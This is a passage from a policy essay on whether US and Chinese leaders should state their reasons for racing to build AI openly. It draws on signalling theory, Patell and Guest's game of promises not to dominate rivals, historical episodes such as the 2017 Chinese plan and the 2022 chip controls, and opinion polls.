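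A public statement also gives hawks abroad something to quote. The economists Baliga and Sjöström model this kind of provocation. Two decision-makers each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Some are always hawks or always doves, but moderates choose according to what they expect from the other side. An extremist who wants conflict sends a public message. The message can make both sides more hawkish if each is more inclined to be hawkish when it expects the other to be, as in a stag hunt. A hawkish extremist can't do this if expecting a hawkish opponent makes each side less inclined to be hawkish, as in chicken. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, a plain-language account of their work, gives the example of the 2008 attack in Mumbai, which raised tensions when Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India.

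A general in Beijing who wants a larger budget could use an American speech in the same way. Amodei's sentence about authoritarian states is easy to quote without his account of when Anthropic would slow down. If he had left that sentence out, hawks would have had one less quotation. But they could still have pointed to the export controls, and the extremist in the model doesn't need evidence.

The third effect is on the speaker. Slowing down will politically damage a politician who has promised to win the race, since opponents can call it surrender. Even a rival that already knew the politician's intentions would learn from the promise that those intentions had become harder to change.

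### Cheap talk, tied hands and sunk costs

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no expense or penalty, so someone with different intentions could make it just as easily. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by arranging to face a penalty later if they don't follow through. Fearon had in mind penalties imposed by voters and other domestic audiences. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilizing troops.

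Tied hands work by changing what the leader will want to do when the time comes. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s, when the United States needed other countries to believe that it would go to war to defend its interests around the world (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). Sunk costs don't change later incentives, because the money is gone whatever the leader does next. They are convincing only if someone less serious wouldn't have spent the money.

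Many actions cost money whatever the outcome and also improve the chance of winning. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that military mobilization has both effects. In his model, a state can sometimes bluff successfully, unlike in models that include only one of them. Building data centres also has both effects. The owners have already spent the money and are now better placed to win, so they have less reason to stop. But rivals can't be sure from even a very large building programme how determined its owners are.

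A leader can say "We intend to win" whether or not it is true, and the statement commits the leader only if somebody would punish a retreat. Punishment is less certain for AI than for a promise to defend an ally, because there is no agreed measure of a lead. A president could slow down and still claim to have won by citing whichever benchmark looked best.

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. If two friends want to meet at a station, each can believe the other's message about which entrance to use. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that messages can also be informative in a model of an arms race. Nearly every player in their game would most like neither side to arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few players always prefer to arm. Without communication, fear of those few can make an arms race certain. If they are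 rare enough, letting players exchange messages first can reduce the probability of an arms race to nearly zero. Players who always prefer to arm can still lie, but they are too rare to destroy the others' trust.

Whether a public statement about AI can calm a rival therefore depends on what the rival already thinks of the speaker. Washington could reassure Beijing only if Beijing already believed that the US probably wouldn't race regardless of what China did. After several years of export controls, Beijing may not believe that.

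### "We would stop if you stopped"

A leader might say, "We race only because you do, and would stop if you stopped." A leader for whom this is true has good reason to say it, but so does one who intends to race whatever happens. In response, the rival might pause and fall behind, or put off an attack on the leader's data centres, and voters at home might blame the rival for the race.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the leader is sincere. If sincere and insincere leaders would both always make the statement, hearing it should not change the rival's estimate. With the payoffs used earlier for the stag hunt, the rival needs to be more than two-thirds confident to hold back, so it keeps racing.

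Now suppose the leader also offers to let foreign inspectors into its data centres during a joint pause. A sincere leader would always make this offer, but a determined racer would make it only a quarter of the time, for fear of being caught. The rival's confidence that the leader is sincere should rise to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.86

and the rival can safely hold back. Real inspections would be less persuasive, since even a sincere leader might refuse them to protect trade secrets or military plans. If a sincere leader made the offer only half the time, an offer would raise the rival's confidence to 0.75, which is still enough. The offer is persuasive to the extent that a dishonest leader would find it harder to make than an honest one.

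Being specific helps for the same reason. The bare statement leaves open what counts as stopping, who would check and who would go first. A leader who doesn't want to stop can exploit this by choosing a condition that the rival will never meet, or that nobody can verify. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay proposing principles for a summit between the two countries, makes a more specific proposal. When a new model passes a defined capability threshold, others would get time to strengthen their defences, and Beijing would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's. According to the essay, though, a credible conversation about control is unlikely to be possible until China has comparable capabilities. A country that stops while it is behind is agreeing to stay behind, so it may see even a sincere offer from the leading country as a trap.

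The leader also has to believe the rival's answer. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, accuses China of consistently accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent other countries from enforcing its obligations. Someone who accepts this would want any pause to depend on inspections rather than trust. A leader can still state the condition openly and include inspections in it.

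Even a statement with no evidence behind it may be worth making. If a rival expects any sincere leader to say that it would stop, the rival will take silence as a bad sign.

### Promising not to abuse a lead

Patell and Guest study a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The aim is to keep an adversary from attacking before the United States gains that power. American strategists already discuss such attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, forecast that countries would use cyberattacks or even physical strikes to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, according to the summary in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

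Under this strategy, the United States could keep building as fast as before, so the promise doesn't address some worries a rival might have, such as the risk of an accident. But a rival that races only because it fears being dominated would have less reason to race if it trusted the promise.

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal. Two are Fearon's, and two come from Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

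| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Can it make a promise not to trample believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that voters and allies would enforce | Only if the penalty exceeds the gains from domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | No |
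| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if the assets are worth more than the gains from domination |

Two problems make all of these harder to use. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger. A penalty that looks large now might look trivial then, and other countries might no longer be able to impose one at all. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. A government that honestly intends to leave others alone might lose an election, or might become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

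### Why sunk costs fail

The formal version of their argument is a short game. A state that is about to gain overwhelming power is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state knows which. It can first send a signal. Its adversary then decides whether to start a war, in which each side would lose *c*. If there is no war, the state gains the power and decides whether to use it against the adversary, which would then lose *V<sub>B</sub>*, more than it would lose in a war. An aggressive state would gain *V<sub>D</sub>* from using the power, while a restrained state would gain nothing.

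Let *c* be 10 and *V<sub>D</sub>* be 50. A restrained state would give up as much as 10 to convince the adversary not to attack, because it would lose that much in a war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 60, because avoiding war saves it 10 and lets it go on to gain 50. Any sacrifice too large for the aggressive state is therefore also too large for the restrained one. Sunk costs usually work as signals because sincere actors will give up more than pretenders, which isn't true here.

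Gestures like spending heavily on diplomacy or safety research can be valuable, but an adversary that fears domination has no reason to take the expense itself as proof of good intentions.

Tied hands work by penalizing a state that tramples its adversary. If the penalty is at least 50, an aggressive state has nothing to gain from trampling, so the adversary can relax without finding out which kind of state it faces. A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit, but they cite a survey experiment which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

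The weakness of these penalties suggests that public statements may bind leaders more tightly to racing than to holding back. A president who promised to win and then slowed down would give opponents an easy line of attack, while one who promised restraint and then pressed an advantage might face very little penalty.

The game also shows how much a possible change of government matters. If the adversary thinks a restrained state will turn aggressive with probability *p*, and will then trample it, Patell and Guest find that it refrains from war only if

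*p* ≤ *c* / *V<sub>B</sub>*

When *c* is 10 and *V<sub>B</sub>* is 40, the adversary will attack if it puts that chance above a quarter. But this applies when the adversary relies on the character of the people in charge. A large enough penalty would restrain their successors too, unless they valued domination even more.

Reducible costs are the most promising signals in the table. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. For AI, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States trampled an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest admit that a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, and that the United States currently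 seems very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement.

Patell and Guest also consider more modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Each step would be weak alone, but they hope several together might be enough. Diplomacy would support these steps. They treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk, but think officials give some evidence of what they want by stressing the same goals for years. Regular contact also gives the adversary a chance to notice if those goals change.

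### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

In the game, the adversary is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power. A real adversary would probably doubt whether AI can provide such power, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample anyone. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance much easier.

Keep the threshold of a quarter from the last example, and suppose the adversary puts the chance that the United States would want to trample it at 0.8. If it is certain about the first two questions, American promises would have to bring that figure down to 0.25. If it puts each of the first two at 0.6, its overall estimate of being trampled is

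0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.29

and a fall from 0.8 to just under 0.7 would be enough to prevent an attack. Weak evidence might achieve that.

The same arithmetic shows how a candid speech could backfire. Suppose a president says that AI will give its first owner unchallengeable power, that America is about to get it, and that America will use it kindly. The adversary half-believes the promise of kindness and lowers 0.8 to 0.6. But it also believes the other two claims and raises its estimate for each from 0.6 to 0.9. Its overall estimate is now about 0.49, so the speech has made an attack more likely even though part of it was reassuring. Patell and Guest notice a similar risk in some of their own proposals. For instance, new rules for secret weapons programmes might lead an adversary to think that AI-derived weapons were on the way.

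In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller advises a country leading the race not to oversell what artificial general intelligence could do for its military if its rival is insecure. But he adds that the American government's statements have little influence compared with those of companies that exaggerate to attract investment. Those companies would keep exaggerating even if a president said nothing.

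Fearon argues in a chapter for the same collection that AI will not give anyone a reliable way to disarm a nuclear state that prepares properly, or a perfect defence against its missiles. If he is right, China and the United States have less to fear from each other's progress. Leaders who agree with him could calm a rival by openly explaining why they don't expect to dominate it, and would have less reason to race themselves.

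### What other writers mean by restraint

Three other publications from 2026 consider restraint or stability, but their recommendations differ. In a February essay for RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposed that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks promises alone wouldn't work because there is too little trust, but that they would provide a baseline for further measures. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.

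In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whatever course it takes. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new weapons, and they say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Resilience has the advantage that a country can build it without persuading its rival of anything.

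Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, writing for CSIS, use "restraint" differently, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more investment at home. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, but they favour light regulation so that American companies can keep growing.

None of these proposals is a promise to stop building if China stops. A leader who announced only "restraint" could be promising not to attack, not to dominate or to keep fewer troops abroad, and a rival worried about the speed of development might not be reassured by any of these.

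### Which reasons are news

Beijing already knows that AI matters. According to China Brief (2025), a 2017 plan from China's State Council made AI with "strong generalization capabilities" a research target, and Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. In January 2025, the Chinese military's newspaper ran a full-page article on how artificial general intelligence would change warfare. An English translation posted on LessWrong, *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), has made the article easier to read abroad.

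The more extreme belief, that a short lead could settle everything, may be less familiar to rivals or less accepted by them. Mazarr wrote in February that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model, and did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They could already read Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for the opposite view, but they would learn something new if an American president said candidly that the government believed it and was planning accordingly. Of the reasons for racing, this is the one where an open statement would most plausibly tell rivals something new, and where the news could do the most damage.

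Rivals judge for themselves who is ahead. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved in cycles that partly follow the country's view of its own technological position. A boast from Washington adds little to that view, particularly since DeepSeek's model cast doubt on the idea of a secure American lead in January 2025, as Williams recounts. Data that outsiders can check, or results from unreleased models, could change it.

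Rivals learn little from a stated intention to win, since they can already infer it from export controls and Washington has announced it repeatedly. It is much less clear what the winner would do with its power, but rivals can't learn that from a statement either, because the speaker may not know and may be out of office by then.

The conditions for slowing down are the part of an open statement most likely to be new to rivals, because leaders seldom state them and nobody can infer them from seeing data centres built. They are also hard to believe. Mueller warns that foreign audiences will pick out words and actions that fit their existing suspicions, and will give actions more weight when the two conflict. A rival is therefore likely to believe a leader's stated ambition at once but wait for proof of the offer to slow down. To make that offer credible, the leader would have to publish terms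 that others can check and show some willingness to be bound by them.

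## What followed open talk of an AI race

If open statements make rivals speed up, there should be cases where a government announced that it meant to lead in AI and a rival worked faster as a result. The obvious candidates are China's 2017 AI plan, American statements around the 2022 chip controls, and the 2025 American AI plan. All three drew reactions, but each came with policies that gave rivals reason to respond even without the statements. Many of the reactions were also speeches and complaints, which don't show that a rival's AI work sped up.

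### China's plan and Putin's remark

In July 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to bring the country's "AI industry competitiveness" to a "world-leading level" by 2030, as Futurism translates it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for the Pentagon's AI spending to rise fivefold. The Pentagon's request for AI funding then grew from roughly $800 million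 in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Americans were still using the plan's target date eight years later. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

This is probably the best available support for the idea that declaring an ambition makes a rival hurry, but it is hard to say how much the declaration contributed. The plan also set policy, and Americans would have noticed the resulting investment even if China had not announced the plan. The commission wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern Americans, and of these only the plans were statements. The larger budget requests came at least four years later, after AI had improved a great deal. Some of the people who cited China's ambitions were also selling AI to the Pentagon.

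On September 1, 2017, six weeks after the Chinese plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Three days later, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Putin's remark comes closer than the Chinese plan to testing the effect of words alone, since he announced no large programme with it. People quoted it for years, but there is little sign that any government sped up its AI work because of it, perhaps because Russia was not a leading developer. Putin had also said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share what it learned, but far fewer people remember this.

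### The chip controls of 2022

On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sullivan called his general approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a small number of critical technologies, as The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on keeping ahead of China* (2026) explains.

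Werner lists several Chinese responses. In the summer of 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in chipmaking. It also sped up work on its own chipmaking tools and changed its tax incentives to encourage research. In May 2024, it announced a $47.5 billion fund for the domestic chip industry.

Nearly all of this looks like a response to the controls themselves. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best American chips, so Beijing would have wanted a domestic supply even if Washington had never explained the controls. It was also already paying to develop one. The 2024 fund was the third of its kind, and the first two, in 2014 and 2019, came before the controls.

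Sullivan's speech could still have made some difference. Someone in Beijing who hoped the controls were a narrow measure against the Chinese military would have found that harder to believe after reading it, and might have prepared for more restrictions. But the speech and the controls came too close together for anyone to separate their effects, and the tighter controls Washington introduced a year later would have ended that hope anyway.

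### What Biden officials said in private

Two days before Trump's second inauguration, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published an interview with Sullivan and a summary of its reporters' background conversations with senior Biden officials. The officials had raised concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the reporters found them "unusually blunt in private" about China. The officials "basically said" that every move aimed to keep China from beating the United States to AI and that nothing else mattered. This is the reporters' paraphrase of several unnamed people, and Sullivan did not say it on the record. He told Axios that Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI.

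This is the only episode here with evidence that leaders said different things in public and in private, so any benefits of reticence should appear in it. However, their public statements were not very mild. At a White House briefing that same month, Sullivan said, "We have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records Biden saying that "America — not China — must lead". A Chinese official who overheard the private conversations would have learned mainly that the administration's other aims mattered less than it suggested in public.

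Officials may have made one larger omission. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT, important members of the administration grew concerned about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Policy circles in Washington adopted the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Officials seldom explained these beliefs in speeches, and a rival could not have confidently inferred them from the chip controls.

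The milder public line does not seem to have made Beijing's interpretation more charitable. In a speech in July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations was already complaining of "technological hegemony" and accusing some developed countries of obstructing others' progress. He could infer the purpose of the controls from the controls themselves, without an official stating it openly.

On the other hand, saying little about a race may have left room for diplomacy. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the risks AI poses to national security. The agreement might have been harder to reach for a president who had spent the previous two years saying that nothing mattered except beating China.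 That is a guess, and later events under a much more outspoken president count against it.

### The American plan of 2025

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its opening line describes a race for global dominance. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes another passage, on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The accompanying measures included removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction and buying more AI for the government.

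Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

This is the clearest example in the record of a reaction to something said, but it is one person's remark, relayed by another. The participant complained that the sentence had weakened the people in China who wanted more caution. The argument for secrecy requires a different harm, that China would now build faster, and the participant did not say that.

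Chinese policy did not obviously turn towards a race over the following months. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference three days after the plan by proposing an international organization for cooperation on AI, but his government must have prepared the proposal before the plan came out. In August, the State Council published its AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint. It is about spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence, though a month might be too short for an American plan to affect such a document. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious and nothing connects it to the American plan.

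None of these official statements is a full and candid disclosure. The State Council published a goal without explaining why a rival must not reach it first, and the White House advertised its ambition without saying when it would slow down. This history is therefore some evidence of how rivals react to boasts and export controls, but very little evidence of how they would react to a leader frankly explaining its reasons, with conditions attached. Amodei's essays from the autumn of 2026 come closer to such an explanation, but it is too early to know whether they changed anyone's plans in China.

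Competitors have reacted more visibly to products than to speeches. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not disclose its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that this gave competitors a goal they knew was achievable. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek would have learned just as much from o1's release if OpenAI had never mentioned China.

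### Whether race talk fulfils itself

The idea that talk of an AI race could help create one goes back at least to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*. They considered risks such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also thought the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement of its goals.

Ó hÉigeartaigh took a stronger position in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), writing that the story of China racing for superintelligence and permanent dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this passage with approval and compares the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases studied by the political scientist Jack Snyder, in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in aggressive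 policies exaggerated foreign threats. On this account, officials may repeat the exaggeration without lying, because they get their picture of the rival from people who gain from making it look frightening.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University explains in *Beyond the AI Race* how talk of an AI race might reinforce itself. Officials who think of AI as a race see even defensive measures as hostile, and anyone who proposes cooperation appears to be giving something away. The second effect appeared in Washington in the spring of 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer. Xiao offers no data, but the argument does not depend on either country building AI faster. Mistrust alone could do damage, for instance if one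 government mistook a malfunctioning AI system for an attack.

Arbel and Tokson think that the metaphor of a race creates a security dilemma. In their account, talk of a race persuades people at home to invest faster, and the rival country is alarmed by that investment rather than by the talk itself. If so, leaders who kept their reasons quiet but spent the same amount would alarm the rival just as much.

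Others believe that the rivalry has deeper causes than rhetoric. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated the world's AI, its models would carry the Communist Party's values. Someone who worries about that has a reason to compete whether or not anyone calls it a race. The order of events also suggests that the rivalry began before the AI rhetoric. Werner traces the American turn towards trade wars with China to 2016, and the Chinese military was holding its seminars on AlphaGo that year, before either government had published a plan to lead in AI.

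Both views could be partly right. Conflicts over trade, Taiwan and military power might explain why the countries compete, while race talk might affect what they compete over. A rivalry over exports and factories is less dangerous than a race to build superintelligence, so it would matter a great deal if American rhetoric turned the first into the second. The test is whether Chinese officials have adopted the American idea of what the race is about.

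### How Chinese officials describe AI

So far, most Chinese officials have not taken up the American talk of an AI race. China's main economic planning body, writing in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The publication Transformer contrasts this with the American habit of treating AI as something closer to a nuclear weapon. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

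Public statements are poor evidence of private intentions, since Chinese leaders might conceal their reasons for racing just as American leaders might. Their actions are better evidence. The Chinese government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project to build AGI would need. Chinese companies were also spending far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, which has said it wants to build AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the chip controls complicate this comparison, because a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips will focus on efficiency and practical uses whatever its leaders would prefer.

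People who think race talk is self-fulfilling usually say that China is not racing to superintelligence, but that American talk of a race will make it do so. Americans have been talking about an AI race with China since 2017. If China is still not racing to superintelligence, then nine years of talk have not yet had the predicted effect. The effect could still come, because rhetoric about superintelligence is newer than rhetoric about AI in general.

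### Trump, Xi and "joint guardrails"

The two governments also discussed limits despite years of race talk. In July 2026, Trump confirmed that AI would be on the agenda for his September summit with Xi (Seth and Quaggin, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Such a channel was one of the small steps Xiao Qian had recommended.

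The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reports both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks included this. A few months earlier, Bessent had written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard.

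These talks are evidence against the view that declaring a race prevents cooperation, since Xi met Trump even though Trump had said repeatedly that whoever wins AI wins. They are much weaker evidence that the rhetoric did no harm. An agreement with no published terms is easy to make, and the two countries might have reached a better one, or reached it sooner, if their officials had not spent years describing each other as opponents in a race. The fear of losing control of AI might also have grown enough to outweigh the rhetoric.

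### Race talk at home

Even if no rival hears it, a public statement can speed up a race by persuading the speaker's own country to spend more or regulate less. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Sacks said of Washington. Technology companies and investors have repeatedly tried this. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 comments on the coming action plan. The company used the rivalry to support every proposal it made, from faster construction of data centres to weaker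 copyright restrictions on training data.

Some of the talk is also directly about safety. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI in a variety of systems and wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was citing a rival as the reason to accept AI that might not do what its users intend. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this kind of bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and discusses it in relation to both China and the United States.

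It is less clear how often the argument succeeds. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but gave reasons other than the race. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters had called important in the race against China, but Congress then declined to enact it. People also cite the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to stay ahead, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, thought America would win by getting the world, including China, to run on American technology. Appealing to the race may help people promote whichever policy they already prefer.

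Even if the domestic harm is large, it is a weak argument for secrecy. Private race talk is at least as open to abuse as public race talk, because citizens and legislators can challenge what a company says in an advertisement or at a hearing, but not what it says in a private briefing. In 2017, according to a New Yorker story that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

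### What experiments and polls have found

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested some of these messages in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 GovAI report, describes the experiment. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short articles. One called for the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official. Another presented Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning, with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for all humanity.

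Participants then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI even if it worsened the race, and with working hard to cooperate with China even if the United States lost some advantages. The nationalist article had no detectable effect on agreement with either policy. Only the Musk warning had one, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, although the GovAI summary uses the word "slightly". Many people saw no conflict between the policies, as the correlation between the two answers was just −0.05. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of hearing about a race for the first time, because even the control group had just heard about one.

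A more recent poll suggests that people respond more strongly to what a rival does. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI weapons in the spring of 2025, and 39 percent supported developing them while 48 percent were opposed. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building such weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Most people's first reaction to a rival's programme may be to want one too. But respondents were asked to assume the programme existed, and someone who only heard a foreign leader boast of one would have more reason to doubt it.

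Evidence from China is scarcer. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. Companies use personal data to build AI, so hearing about the race could slightly speed up China's side of it. However, the participants were ordinary users, who have no say over how many data centres China builds. A registered design that appears to belong to the same project, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, separates information about competition from information about hostile American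 policies, whereas the historical cases mix words with measures.

*International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy* (Brutger and Pond, 2025) similarly found that Americans were especially concerned about laws that would put their companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Its experiment concerned competition law rather than AI, but lobbyists argue that regulation in both areas would create this disadvantage.

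Americans say it is important to lead in AI, but most favor stricter safety rules when polls make them choose. In 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI, without mentioning any tradeoff, and 72 percent rated it 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Change Research asked 2,702 voters to weigh leadership against safety in April 2026. Its report, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A poll in March 2025 had a similar result. People in other countries also support rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed AI rules, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale.

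The public also doubts that America is winning. In a June 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many people said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, and many weren't sure. Trump was telling them that the United States was ahead. Voters who disagree with him would benefit from hearing the evidence behind his claim. Secrecy would keep that evidence from them, a drawback that the argument for secrecy tends to leave out.

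None of these studies compares explaining an AI build-up openly with saying nothing about it. To do that, researchers would have to show one group a leader's full reasons for racing, including the conditions for slowing down, a second group only a boast, and a third the same build-up with no explanation. They would also need participants who resemble the officials of a rival government.

### Warnings that attract competitors

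People who warn that AI could be catastrophically powerful mostly want developers to slow down. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that they sped developers up instead. By announcing that AGI was near, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus also thought the warnings greatly exaggerated what the models could do, and progress since then suggests he was wrong about that. But his argument doesn't depend on the warnings being exaggerated, because an accurate warning that a technology will be immensely powerful should attract even more competitors than a false one.

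Some of the history fits the view that talking openly about the race makes it worse. Transformer reports that researchers alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress left to found Anthropic, now one of its main competitors. Citing Wired, it also credits important work on the 2022 chip controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Fear of powerful AI therefore contributed to the founding of a new competitor and to the chip controls that Beijing retaliated against.

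It is harder to show that public warnings were responsible. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so they already knew about its models. OpenAI began in a similar way. In May 2015, Altman wrote privately to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had not announced a race, but the two men were worried because it had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before.

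## What silence did in earlier arms races

Another weakness in the argument for secrecy is that a leader's silence may alarm rivals more than an open statement would, because they have to guess and may guess something worse than the truth.

### What a rival can infer from silence

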